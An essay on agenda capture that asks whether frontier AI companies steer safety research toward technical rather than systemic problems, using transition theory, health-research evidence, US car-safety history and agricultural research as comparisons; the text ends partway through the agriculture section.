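# How dominant companies and funders shape which AI safety problems get studied

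## What incumbents are and how influence over a research agenda can be detected

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Most of their funding comes from companies that build AI, donors who made their fortunes in technology, and a few governments. The largest of these companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general AI models and are called frontier AI companies. They employ a large share of the field's researchers and sell the products whose dangers those researchers study.

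A company that pays for safety research may influence which dangers people study. Suppose a company hires fifty safety researchers. They might work on making a model refuse to help with weapons, or on detecting when it deceives its users. Both are technical problems, which researchers address by changing or testing the model itself. The fifty might instead study what happens to wages when employers replace staff with the model, or what happens to a democracy in which three firms own the systems that everyone relies on. Those are systemic problems, which arise from how people deploy, own, use and govern AI. If nearly all fifty work on technical problems, the company's money may have shifted the research agenda, but they might have chosen the same problems anyway.

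Critics have complained about the AI safety research agenda for some years. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 commentary in Science, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and said that big AI companies were reportedly investing in it while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. But an agenda can be inadequate without a sponsor having made it so, and telling whether one did requires some idea of how established companies exert influence and what traces it leaves.

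### Niches, regimes and incumbents

The field of transition studies explains how sectors such as energy and transport change, and why they resist change. Its dominant framework is the multi-level perspective. *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (Wesche and Hendriks, 2026) describes its three levels as niches, the regime and the landscape. Niches are sheltered spaces where outsiders develop new technologies that could not yet survive in an ordinary market. The regime is the set of technologies, rules, skills and beliefs that keeps a sector as it is, though some scholars use the word only for the rules and institutions. The landscape is everything outside the sector that affects it, from wars and recessions to slow cultural change.

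German electricity is a good example. In the 1980s it came mostly from coal and nuclear plants, while wind and solar were a niche, expensive and performing poorly. The Chernobyl accident of 1986, a landscape shock, turned many Germans against nuclear power and led some farmers and activists to put up their own wind turbines. In 1990, while reunification preoccupied the government, parliament passed a law requiring utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price. Hardly anyone expected much of it. In 1994 Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought renewables would probably never exceed 4% of supply, but by 2022 they had reached 44.6%.

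The large utilities spent much of that time lobbying against the payments for renewables, merging with one another and investing in new coal and gas plants. In 2010 they produced only 6.5% of the country's renewable electricity. When their incomes fell after 2011, they began to reorganise. One of them, E.ON, split in two so that one half could concentrate on renewables, grids and services.

These utilities were incumbents, established organisations with large resources and a stake in how a sector now works. They stayed on their old course partly because of deliberate efforts like the lobbying, and partly because they had already sunk money in power stations. Wesche and Hendriks also list routines and mindsets that, even if nobody intends it, blind people to whatever lies outside their usual focus.

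Frank Geels, who gave the multi-level perspective its full form in 2002, distinguished in 2014 four forms of power that incumbents use to resist change:

- Instrumental power is the use of money, staff and access to get one's way with particular people, for instance by lobbying a minister.
- Discursive power is the ability to shape which issues people discuss and in what terms.
- Material power is the use of capital and technical skill to improve the existing technology, so that replacing it seems less urgent.
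- Institutional power is the advantage that established firms draw from political habits and procedures that already suit them.

Research funding can give a funder instrumental, discursive and material power at once. A grant gives the funder influence over its recipient, gets people discussing the topic it pays for, and may produce results that improve the funder's product. Ford and Newell (2021), in *Regime resistance and accommodation*, argue that incumbent firms keep a regime stable by combining resistance with accommodation. In research, accommodation could mean funding work on the critics' subject in a form the company can accept.

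These concepts supply a vocabulary but have not been tested as a theory. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) observes that the multi-level perspective relies on metaphor and qualitative case studies, and lacks formal models that could predict when a new regime will overtake an old one. According to *Unpacking 'regime resistance' in low-carbon transitions* (2019), an analysis of lobbying over British electricity policy, scholars have asserted in general terms that incumbents resist change more often than they have tested the claim in specific cases. Stirling (2018) argues in *How Deep Is Incumbency?* that private interests help decide which directions research takes, and that feasible and better alternatives go unsupported as a result. Stirling also warns that talk of "the regime" makes power look more compact and easier to deal with than it is.

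Care is also needed because incumbents do not all behave alike. Turnheim and Sovacool (2019), in *Forever stuck in old ways?*, objected to a tendency in the field to portray incumbents as "villains", and urged colleagues to study how they differ from one another, change position over time and sometimes use their resources to support change. Later evidence supports this view. Kungl (2025), in *Incumbent firms in sustainability transitions*, reviewed 174 case studies from energy, transport, food and heavy industry, and sorted the 41 most suitable cases into six types of firm. Twenty-eight of the 41 cases fell into types with an ambivalent influence on the transition, six into a rather passive type, five into a type that obstructs change and two into one that supports it. Kungl's most relevant finding for research agendas concerns joint research projects. Incumbents can give these projects momentum,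 but the scholars who study them typically think that incumbents' presence makes the work less radical.

### Undone science and agenda capture

Influence is hardest to detect when it keeps research from being done. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title term for research that social movements or other civic groups want but that goes unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They argue that because research is expensive and elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, knowledge tends to grow where the interests of privileged groups lie. They call this "only a tendency", because funders differ, elites disagree, scientists keep some autonomy and some projects need no grant.

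One of their cases concerns chlorine. In the early 1990s, environmental groups around the Great Lakes of North America argued that the chemical industry should give up most uses of chlorine because so many chlorinated compounds had turned out to be toxic and persistent. Industry and government scientists examined these compounds one at a time to see whether each was provably harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the United States and Canada, wanted to judge the whole class together. Chemists had spent a century developing chlorine products, while far less effort had gone into chlorine-free alternatives, and this neglected research was the undone science. Testing every chlorinated substance individually was, on the critics' account, undoable, because there were tens of thousands of them, perhaps hundreds of thousands. The choice to study single substances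 was enough to favour the industry, without anyone falsifying results. AI safety researchers face a comparable choice when they decide whether to test one model or study the industry that deploys it.

Agenda capture means influence by an interested party over which problems people study, whether or not any result is false. It differs from the better-known funding effect, in which industry-sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* treats the two separately. The distinction matters because checking a study's methods can expose a biased result but cannot reveal a question that nobody asked. The first strategy listed in *The Science for Profit Model*, an account of how corporations influence science, is to fund research that may be sound but whose focus guarantees an outcome "safe"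 for industry.

Regulatory capture, unlike agenda capture, is influence that makes public rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In 1997, German utilities tried to change the rules by pressing their government to cut the payments for wind and solar power, but parliament rejected the cut after public protests. If they had paid universities to study only the drawbacks of wind power, they would have been trying to influence the research agenda. Agenda capture can make regulatory capture easier, since regulators work with whatever evidence exists. But proof of one is not proof of the other, because a company may lobby hard against an AI law and leave its safety researchers free to choose their topics, or do the reverse.

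### What health research has found

The best evidence on agenda capture comes from health research. In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review, a type of study that maps the available evidence on a question. They searched three large databases for work published up to September 2017 and included 36 empirical studies and systematic reviews on how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions. They excluded articles that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions.

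Nineteen of the 36 articles compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour questions about things that somebody can sell. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives Fabbri's examples of medical companies funding research on drugs and devices, and food companies funding more research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets. Seven articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. They describe companies drawing up research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits, then spreading those agendas through conferences, committees and joint initiatives with outsiders. The last ten articles used surveys and interviews. Researchers generally knew that a sponsor could influence their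 priorities, and industry money was associated with a shift towards applied, commercial work. Their views on whether industry should have a say in the agenda tended to depend on whether they accepted its money.

These groups of studies do not carry equal weight. The nineteen comparisons each look at a single point in time. They show that topics and sponsors are correlated, but a company may have picked scientists who were already doing the work it liked. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out a different problem with interviews, which is that people may not notice what has shaped their own agenda. It also reports that some studies of universities found that ties to industry skewed academic agendas, while others found no significant skew. Readers of the Sydney review might overlook this disagreement. The seven document studies are the strongest because they show companies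 planning the influence, but they are also the fewest, and they concern industries notorious enough for someone to have obtained the documents.

Fabbri and colleagues also looked at research projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% of these dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, compared with 10% on highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. This fits press investigations of Coca-Cola's efforts to turn attention from sugary drinks to sedentary habits. However, the University of Sydney acknowledges that only two sponsors, Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre belonging to Mars, had disclosed enough for the researchers to analyse. We also cannot tell from these percentages what the same scientists would have studied with public money.

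### Three grades of evidence

Claims about influence can be sorted into three grades: skew, association and intervention. In a hypothetical case, a company's safety team publishes a hundred papers, two of which are about job loss.

Skew is uneven coverage of topics. If job loss is a serious danger and only two papers in a hundred are about it, coverage is skewed. We can infer almost nothing about the cause from skew alone, because every research field covers some topics more than others.

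Association means that coverage of a topic varies with who funds the research. Suppose a company's researchers devote two papers in a hundred to job loss. If publicly funded researchers with similar training devote twenty, coverage is associated with funding. If they also devote two, the company's money is probably not the reason it publishes so few. The quality of this evidence depends on the comparison group. A company's computer scientists will differ from a university's economists whoever pays them, and people who care about job loss may never apply to an AI company. *Governing science*, a review of how funding and oversight affect the content of research, concludes that little is known on the subject and that only systematic comparison could establish cause and effect.

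Intervention evidence is a record of someone steering or blocking work, such as a memo telling a team to stop studying job loss, a contract forbidding publication, or credible testimony from the people involved. It is the only grade of evidence that shows influence directly, but outsiders rarely see it. According to *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of alcohol industry funding, what we know of the tobacco industry's methods comes largely from American lawsuits of the 1990s, which made over 70 million pages of internal documents public. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* stresses that nobody could examine those methods without the documents. So where no court has opened a company's files, a lack of intervention evidence is only weak evidence that the company didn't interfere. Conversely, one blocked paper proves that a company was willing to interfere, but doesn't show whether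 its interference changed the agenda as a whole.

### Four explanations for a favoured problem

Four explanations could account for why some problems get far more attention than others. The first, sponsor interest, is the suspicion that prompts the inquiry, namely that the favoured problems are those that do not threaten whoever pays for the research. Product usefulness is a milder commercial motive, where sponsors pay for work that improves their products. Disciplinary habit means that researchers study what their training has equipped them to study. Merit means that the favoured problems deserve the attention because they are graver, more urgent or easier to make progress on. The table lists the observations that would support or weaken each explanation.

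| Explanation | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor interest | The sponsor's researchers avoid unwelcome topics that lie within their skills and that other funders support; records show managers steering them away | The sponsor publishes freely on topics that could cost it sales or invite regulation |
| Product usefulness | Findings go into products; the sponsor neglects commercially useless topics even when they are harmless to it | The sponsor spends heavily on work that no product needs |
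| Disciplinary habit | The same topics dominate where the sponsor's money is absent, and did so before it arrived | Researchers with the same training choose other topics when the payer changes |
| Merit | Well-informed people with no stake, or with opposing stakes, rank the topics the same way; neglected topics yield little when someone does fund them | Independent experts rank the neglected topics highly, and work on them pays off |

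In practice, product usefulness and sponsor interest are hard to distinguish. Both explain the nineteen topic comparisons in the health review equally well, although readers often take the comparisons as proof that industry steers science away from its own misdeeds. A drug company that funds research on drugs need not be hiding anything. Separating the two explanations requires a topic that would neither help nor hurt the sponsor, such as the history of how societies have governed dangerous inventions. A company that neglects this topic as thoroughly as its own misconduct is probably just funding research that is useful to its products. Sponsor interest becomes much more likely if the company funds harmless topics generously and avoids only the threatening ones.

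Habit and merit are also difficult to separate because a discipline's habits look like good judgement to the people who have them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda in AI safety to the philosophical writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned their worries into five technical problems. This lineage supports habit as an explanation for the agenda, but it does not show whether the five problems were well chosen. The meaning of "safety" is also in dispute. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that people who apply the word to AI have stretched it well beyond its meaning in the established discipline of safety science, so that it now covers both milder harms and harms of quite different kinds. If they are right, a field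 that leaves out some systemic problems may only be keeping to the older meaning. That would be a partial defence, because it would explain why those problems fall outside "safety" but would not show that anyone else is funding work on them.

A habit may also have begun with a sponsor. Someone involved in the chlorine dispute, who did not even support the phase-out, told the researchers that society could live without chlorine but that we are "captives of our past". Industry had put money into chlorine chemistry for decades, and by the 1990s the preference for it persisted without anyone enforcing it. So when a habit formed and who was paying at the time matter as much as the habit itself.

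Sometimes all four explanations predict the same result. Wesche and Hendriks report that the green innovations now spreading fastest are mostly technologies that fit into existing systems, such as electric cars and solar panels, while deeper changes such as car sharing have stayed small. They say this is because modular technical change is easier and less disruptive, and because it suits ordinary consumers and policymakers as well as incumbent firms. A preference for technical over systemic problems in AI safety could have the same mixture of causes, in which case it would be wrong to attribute it entirely to the companies.

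### Where the comparison with AI companies strains

No published transition study appears to take AI safety research as its case. The closest is probably Herrera (2026). *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* treats the whole AI economy as an emerging regime made up of finance, infrastructure, technical capability and productivity. Herrera examines who controls the capital, chips and cloud platforms that others depend on, but does not discuss safety research agendas. The framework is conceptual, with no data to test it. Applying transition studies to AI safety therefore means arguing by analogy, and the analogy fits badly in some places.

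The main difficulty is that frontier AI companies are both challengers and incumbents. To a publisher, a translation agency or a search engine, they look like newcomers that threaten an old business, as wind turbines did in the 1990s. Within AI, they are the established powers. Kungl defines incumbents as the firms that, at a given time, hold a central position in keeping a particular system going, so a firm's status can differ between systems and change over time. Tesla was a challenger in early research on electric cars, and Kungl now counts it among the incumbents. By this definition, OpenAI and Anthropic can be called incumbents in AI development, the sector that matters for safety research, even though they are upstarts nearly everywhere else.

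The origins of some AI companies make their motives harder to infer than those of tobacco companies. People worried about the dangers of advanced AI founded OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In the tobacco case, belief in the danger conflicted with commercial interest, so when companies paid for research on other causes of disease, the motive was not hard to guess. The leaders of an AI company may sincerely believe that a misbehaving model is the gravest danger, and may also profit from research that makes models behave. The same papers could then reflect the founders' view of what matters most, usefulness to the product, or the sponsor's interests. Chronology can help somewhat. If the founders held a view before they had a product to protect, the product cannot explain it. If they once pressed a concern and the company dropped it when it became expensive, that would be much stronger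 evidence of commercial influence than the absence of a concern they never had.

Energy researchers also broadly agree on their goal. They can call a utility obstructive because they know that emissions have to fall. AI safety researchers have no such agreement on what a safe outcome would look like, or on how much of the danger lies in the models and how much in the companies and governments that use them. Describing systemic research as the promising niche and technical research as the regime that holds it back assumes that systemic problems deserve more attention than they get. That still has to be shown before the merit explanation can be rejected.

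## Car safety in the United States: from blaming drivers to redesigning cars

For much of the twentieth century, people concerned with American road safety disagreed about whether the danger came from cars or drivers. Geels and Penna (2015), in *Societal problems and industry reorientation*, studied how American car makers responded to road deaths between 1900 and 1995. The companies long denied that a car's design affected whether people died in it. They gave way reluctantly in the mid-1960s, under pressure from public opinion and policymakers. They did not thoroughly change their technology, beliefs and mission until the late 1980s, when buyers had begun to want safety.

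Albaum (2005) tells much of this history in detail in *Safety Sells*, but was not a neutral observer. Albaum was an officer of a car insurer that supported airbag requirements, and sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which supported the book.

### Careless drivers

For decades, road safety was the work of traffic police, state troopers, driving teachers and many associations led by the National Safety Council. Albaum writes that they generally believed drivers caused almost every accident and manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. They therefore worked for better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful driving. A conference that President Roosevelt appointed in 1936 argued in its first report that engineering protected drivers from their own folly better than law enforcement did. It asked manufacturers to change their cars without waiting for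 the government to make them, but none did.

In 1937 the car industry and allied industries created the Automotive Safety Foundation. Its successor, the Roadway Safety Foundation, says the founders wanted to coordinate work on highway safety and make the industry's effort permanent. The founding date doesn't show which projects the Foundation funded or turned down, although its closeness to Roosevelt's conference invites suspicion. Kelley (2004), a safety advocate and critic of the industry, writes in *Lessons for addressing obesity from the history of auto hazard control* that by the late 1950s a coalition of domestic car companies and highway builders dominated the mainstream "traffic safety" movement.

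Driver education illustrates what this meant for research. After the Second World War, high schools across the country began teaching teenagers to drive. Car companies supplied free cars and, along with insurers, supported the coursework. From the early 1950s safety officials regarded these courses as essential, yet nobody evaluated them systematically until the 1970s. Studies from 1975 through the 1980s found that the courses did not reduce crashes among the people who took them. The courses even seemed to do harm, because they led young people to start driving earlier.

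Kelley says that the real purpose of the courses was to sell more cars by lowering the age of drivers, but cites no document that shows this. Whatever the motive, nobody funded a proper test of whether driving lessons prevent crashes for more than twenty years, and the companies that supported the lessons had no commercial reason to want one.

### Research on the second collision

Meanwhile, a few people had begun to ask what injures someone in a crash. Usually the person hits the inside of the car, or is thrown out and hits the road. Engineers can reduce both kinds of injury no matter who caused the crash. Doctors noticed this early. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who treated facial injuries from crashes, fitted seat belts in his family's car and designed a padded dashboard. He got Walter Chrysler's attention, and the 1937 Dodge had safer handles and knobs. Then the Second World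 War came, and the established manufacturers neglected interior safety.

Hugh DeHaven had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why he had lived. In 1942 he reported that the human body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across it, so structures that soften and spread the impact should save lives in cars as well as aircraft. His paper led to a crash-injury project at Cornell Medical School. Using Indiana State Police data, researchers there found in 1952 that most fatal rural crashes involved someone being flung from the car. Among those who stayed inside, doors, steering assemblies and windshields accounted for most deaths. John Stapp, an Air Force medical researcher, showed in laboratory tests that animals and people could survive very abrupt stops.

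In the late 1950s William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, turned these findings into a theory. He combined the psychologist James Gibson's idea that injury requires a transfer of energy with the public health rule that protection works best when it doesn't depend on people's cooperation. Clean water, for example, protects even people who would ignore advice to boil it. Haddon and James Goddard, another public health physician, called the occupant's impact with the car the "second collision" and argued that it mattered more than the first.

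Car companies helped to pay for this research rather than simply suppressing it. By 1955 Ford and Chrysler were funding the Cornell project alongside the Army and the Public Health Service, and General Motors joined them in 1957. The three companies also helped to design the project's crash reports. When the project showed in 1954 that people were dying after being thrown through open doors, manufacturers began to install safer latches.

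This complicates the story but does not overturn it. The companies started paying after DeHaven had established the main point, so they cannot have chosen it, though it is unclear whether they influenced what the project studied later. Other employers and funders supported other work on the second collision. Stapp worked for the Air Force and Haddon for a state government, and a charity for disabled children convened the research group in which Haddon developed the theory. From 1951 to 1961, Liberty Mutual, an insurer that stood to gain from fewer injuries, designed cars whose occupants could survive a crash at 40 to 50 miles an hour. Car makers ignored or derided its two prototypes.

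"Undone science" therefore only loosely describes crash-injury research. A few people did the research with modest support and published it where any engineer could read it. Putting it to use took much longer. Front lap belts became standard in American cars in 1964, twenty-two years after DeHaven's paper.

### Five phases of an issue

Caetano Penna and Frank Geels built the Dialectic Issue LifeCycle model to explain why industries take so long to address a problem. "Dialectic" refers to the struggle between people who press for change and firms that resist it. In the model's ideal form, pressure spreads from activists to the wider public, then to specialist policymakers, national politicians and finally consumers. *Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)* (Penna and Geels, 2014) sets out the model's five phases.

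| Phase | Activists and the public | Politicians | Established firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The problem emerges | Researchers, activists or victims raise it; most people remain unaware | Indifferent | Ignore the problem or play it down |
| 2. Concern rises | Campaign groups form and attract media attention | Express concern and set up committees | Deny the problem or stress uncertainty, form a closed industry front, make small improvements |
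| 3. Political debate | Attention grows; a few "moral consumers" buy alternatives | Hold formal hearings and investigations | Promise voluntary action; call radical solutions unfeasible while exploring them privately |
| 4. Substantive policy | Concern escalates | Pass and enforce laws that change the market | Fight the rules but invest in alternatives; some break ranks |
| 5. Market demand | Mainstream buyers want the solution | May reinforce demand with taxes, subsidies or rules | Compete to supply it and adopt the problem as part of their mission |

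Straith and DeHaven, with few allies and little publicity, belong to the first phase. By 1955 the pressure had grown. The American College of Surgeons wanted stronger doors, secure seats and safety belts, and the American Medical Association wanted a national body to regulate how companies built cars. This fits the second phase imperfectly, because these were professional societies and Albaum finds no organised popular movement behind them. Much as the model would predict, members of a House subcommittee that held hearings on traffic safety in 1956 spent much of their time visiting manufacturers and listening to accounts of the companies' dedication to safety.

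Ford departed from the industry's usual approach by building its 1956 marketing campaign around safety, and it invited DeHaven, Stapp and Straith to the opening event. Ford's survey found that 60% of the public had heard and understood the message, and buyers wanted far more seat belts than the company had planned for. But Chevrolet far outsold Ford in the early part of the model year, Ford quietly replaced safety with other themes in its advertisements, and many in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell". Some Ford executives thought sales would have been even lower without the campaign. A single company's campaign could not show whether safety sells, but company witnesses were still repeating the slogan to senators ten years later.

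In a closed industry front, competitors agree to defend the industry together, usually through a trade association, so that no firm gains by conceding the critics' point. Geels and Penna list arguments that such a front may use, including that the causes are uncertain, that other matters are more urgent and that the critics are uninformed. Blaming driver error supported all three arguments and had the advantage of being partly true, since drivers do cause crashes.

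By 1965 the issue had reached the third phase. Senator Abraham Ribicoff held hearings on the federal role in traffic safety, with help from a young lawyer, Ralph Nader. Senator Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors how much the company had spent on safety research in 1964 and how much profit it had made. They first answered $1.2 million and $1.7 billion. The company later insisted that the research figure should have been $193 million. The large gap between the two research figures suggests that General Motors had no settled idea of what counted as safety research.

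Late that year Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which said that General Motors and Ford had both worked on an inflatable restraint, an early airbag, in about 1958. According to Nader, they had then dropped it and now refused even to communicate with interested outside scientists. In the model this is private hedging, in which a firm explores a radical solution in its laboratories in case a law or a competitor forces it to change, but gives critics no reason to think the solution is within reach. Nader was hostile to the carmakers, but Albaum confirms that both companies actively helped develop airbags at first and later opposed rules that would have required them.

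Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966. When President Johnson asked Congress for a safety law that year, manufacturers offered to write voluntary standards together, under an exemption from antitrust law. Then news broke that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. The detectives were looking for evidence that he had a financial stake in the many lawsuits over the company's Corvair, but they also asked about his personal life, politics and attitude to Jews. The company's president apologised before Ribicoff's subcommittee, and the Automobile Manufacturers Association soon stopped opposing federal standards.

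Both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously. It required the government to set safety standards for new cars and established a public facility for research on crashes and injuries. A companion law, the Highway Safety Act, continued the older work on driver behaviour through the states. Politicians acted well before the market changed. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed* (Gringhuis, 1969) found that the book had influenced people in government who could impose reforms, but had not influenced print advertisements for cars.

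The fourth phase lasted about twenty years. In 1970 the new safety regulator ordered manufacturers to provide automatic protection, which in practice meant airbags, for front seats by July 1973. The companies fought the order, and successive administrations postponed it, rewrote it and finally withdrew it. The Supreme Court ruled against the withdrawal. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, issued a rule to phase in automatic protection, which would be required in every new car after September 1989. Geels and Penna call this pattern "cyclical", because an issue can slip back to an earlier phase when public attention or political will weakens.

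Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that the same manufacturers fiercely opposed exhaust emission rules in the same years, yet cleaner engines arrived much more steadily than airbags did. One earlier explanation they discuss is that the environmental regulator needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadlines, while the safety regulator could postpone its own. Lee and colleagues think this neglects how complex each technology was. Either way, the same firms' resistance had different results, so we can infer little from an industry's hostility about how much its resistance will achieve.

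The model also allows for firms that ask for tougher rules when the rest of their industry doesn't. A company that is ahead on a technology can gain from a law requiring it, because competitors will have to spend more to comply. Ford did something a little like this in 1984, when it proposed a compulsory trial of automatic protection in 5% of every manufacturer's new cars. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen supported the idea, while smaller companies wanted to be exempted. But the trial was much milder than the general requirement the government was considering, so Ford may have wanted to burden its rivals, to escape a stricter rule, or both. The same uncertainty applies when AI companies ask for regulation.

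Consumer demand came last, in the late 1980s according to Geels and Penna, while Albaum thinks driver airbags proved their sales appeal in the early 1990s. By then the 1984 rule had helped to get airbags into cars. The rule also allowed automatic seat belts instead, but customers believed that airbags were safer. Buyers in Canada, Australia and much of Europe later began to ask for airbags too, because the American experience with them had been favourable. So although the industry reoriented when safety began to sell, regulation had already done a good deal to make airbags available.

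### Technology as politics

The original model separates symbolic action, such as advertising or setting up a committee, from substantive action, such as developing new technology. In the model, firms start with symbolic action and move to substantive action as pressure grows. In their study of climate change, Penna and Geels found this too simple, because car makers sometimes developed new technology for political purposes.

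In 1990 General Motors exhibited the Impact, an electric car meant to show that the company could still innovate. The car drew so much praise that General Motors announced it would sell it. California's air regulator took the announcement as a sign that electric cars were nearly ready, and ordered the largest manufacturers to start selling zero-emission vehicles by 1998. General Motors had planned to make 25,000 electric cars a year by 2000, but it shrank the programme in 1992 and had leased only about 760 by 1997.

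In 1991 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler joined the federal government in a battery research consortium. The Department of Energy supplied most of the money, and the companies ran the programme and chose which battery developers received grants. Penna and Geels argue that the consortium improved the companies' reputations, stopped any one company from getting ahead of the others, and gave them control over what regulators learned about batteries. They quote a former General Motors employee who said the companies formed it to hinder product development. In 1993 the three companies joined another partnership, to build a car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel, and in return President Clinton agreed not to raise fuel-economy standards. The companies directed most of that research towards diesel engines and diesel hybrids.

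This matters more for research agendas than anything in the airbag story, because here established companies decided how scientists spent public money. The evidence is limited, though, because much of it comes from books critical of the industry, and one former employee cannot speak for all three companies. The 1993 partnership did develop a lithium-ion battery cell and lighter materials. When the companies told California that batteries were not good enough, an independent panel also concluded that battery cost would be a barrier in 1998. Controlling the American programmes also did not stop foreign competitors. Toyota responded to the partnership and to California's order by developing the Prius, a hybrid car it launched in 1997.

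### Grading the evidence

The record clearly shows that safety institutions spent decades focusing on drivers and gave car design little attention. The evidence linking research topics to funders is weaker. Much of the early crash-injury research depended on support from the military, public health bodies, a charity and an insurer, as we would expect if car makers preferred other subjects. But car makers also funded some of it, and nobody seems to have systematically compared topics by funder.

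Car makers often intervened in car safety, but most of the evidence concerns products, laws and critics rather than research. The detectives, for example, investigated an author. Kelley reports that executives admitted in 1966 to having ignored chances to make cars safer, even when their own engineers urged them to, but this was a decision about what to build. Nader's account of the abandoned airbag work comes closer to showing that a company shut down a line of research, but it is one critic's report. The battery consortium provides stronger evidence that car makers steered research, although on a different problem.

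The focus on drivers probably began with disciplinary habit, and it predates the Automotive Safety Foundation. *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, a summary from the University of North Carolina, describes a first period, from the 1900s to the 1920s, when people already held drivers responsible, mainly for hitting pedestrians. In *Four Paradigms* (2015), the historian Peter Norton warns against judging one era's approach to traffic safety by the standards of another. Police officers and driving teachers naturally worked on drivers, while people with other training saw a different problem. The focus on drivers has also outlasted the dispute. Braun and Randell (2020) argue that road safety researchers constructed the "driver problem" and that others then accepted it as fact. The idea now supports the argument for self-driving cars that if human drivers cause about 90%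 of crashes, replacing them should prevent a similar share of deaths.

Habit doesn't fully explain why car companies did so little work on safer design, because they employed people with the skills to do it. Ford's safety specialists, for example, were working on energy-absorbing steering columns in 1953. A better explanation is that managers didn't think the work would help sell cars. They believed buyers cared about styling and power, not safety, and they invested heavily once airbags proved popular.

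The merit explanation is stronger than critics of the industry usually acknowledge. In 1984 the Department of Transportation estimated that belt laws in every state would prevent about 6,700 deaths a year if 70% of people complied. It estimated that airbags in every car would prevent about 6,800 if belt use stayed at 12.5%. Changing what drivers did could therefore save about as many lives as changing the car, if the law required it. Driver education is much harder to defend on its merits. So is the long neglect of car design, since surgeons and physicians with nothing to sell were calling for urgent improvements to it by 1955.

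The best evidence of sponsor interest is that the companies changed their minds about those same belt laws. For years, Kelley writes, car makers had declined to lobby for them, arguing that wearing a belt was up to the motorist. The 1984 rule required automatic protection, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. Within weeks the companies had decided to campaign for such laws across the country through a new organisation, Traffic Safety Now. Doctors had been recommending belts for thirty years, but until the 1984 rule, belt laws could not save the companies from having to install airbags.

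## Agricultural research: why genetic engineering outgrew agroecology

In agriculture, research on the product flourished while research on the system around it stayed small, the reverse of American car safety, where driver behaviour got most of the attention and research on the car itself was neglected. Vanloqueren and Baret (2009), in *How agricultural research systems shape a technological regime that develops genetic engineering*, tried to explain this imbalance by comparing genetic engineering with agroecology. Both fields were tiny or did not exist before the early 1970s. By 2007 farmers were growing genetically engineered crops on 114 million hectares in 23 countries, while agroecology remained on the margins of agricultural science.

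Genetic engineers change an organism's characteristics by altering its genetic material, using techniques that date from 1973. Their best-known crops are soybeans that survive a herbicide and maize that resists insects. Agroecologists instead apply ecology to the design and management of whole farms. They might sow several varieties of barley together so that disease spreads less easily, grow wheat between rows of walnut trees, or leave grassy banks for the beetles that eat pests.

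Genetic engineering and agroecology control weeds differently. A farmer who plants a herbicide-tolerant crop can spray the whole field and kill the weeds without killing the crop. An agroecologist would rotate crops, sow cover crops, choose varieties that outcompete weeds, and spray only where necessary. In *Hungry for innovation*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Quist, Heinemann and colleagues report that heavy reliance on the herbicide glyphosate led weeds to evolve resistance. They openly favour agroecology, but their point about incentives doesn't depend on that preference. A company can sell seed and herbicide much more easily than the knowledge of when to rotate crops.

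This is the closest historical parallel to the choice in AI safety between fixing a model and changing the system around it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a little like engineering a plant to resist insects, because specialists can do it in a laboratory and nobody else has to reorganise anything. But genetic engineering and agroecology often offer rival solutions to the same problem, such as weeds, whereas a model that refuses to help with weapons does nothing about job loss. A funder who neglects systemic research on AI may therefore leave a problem with no solution.

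### Rival paradigms

Vanloqueren and Baret treat genetic engineering and agroecology as technological paradigms, a term the economist Giovanni Dosi introduced in 1982 for a shared model of which technical problems to solve and which scientific principles and materials to use. People working within a paradigm share an idea of progress, and therefore of which directions to pursue and which to ignore. Genetic engineering is based on reductionism, the practice of understanding a system through its smallest parts, while agroecology is based on studying how the parts interact.

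To find out why one paradigm did so much better, Vanloqueren and Baret conducted 20 to 30 interviews in each of five food chains (wheat, apples, sugar beet, maize and soybeans) in Belgium and Argentina. They also observed public forums on farming and science in Belgium, France, Britain and the EU institutions, read policy documents and reviewed the literature. They used this material to compile fourteen "determinants of innovation", factors that push research towards or away from a paradigm.

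The method is better at showing how influence could work than at measuring it. Vanloqueren and Baret quote only a few of their interviewees and rely on published studies and their own reasoning for much of the rest of their argument. They say that not every factor operates in every institute, and they do not estimate how much each one contributes.

### Policy, patents and partnerships

From the early 1980s, American and European governments linked biotechnology to economic growth and national competitiveness, and they paid for laboratories and trained people in molecular techniques. One scientist said of EU programmes, "You had to have a molecular biologist in your research project". At France's national agricultural research institute, molecular biologists filled fewer than 10% of new posts in the 1970s and more than 20% between 1988 and 1997. Sustainable farming gained a noticeable place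 on public research agendas only in the late 1990s.

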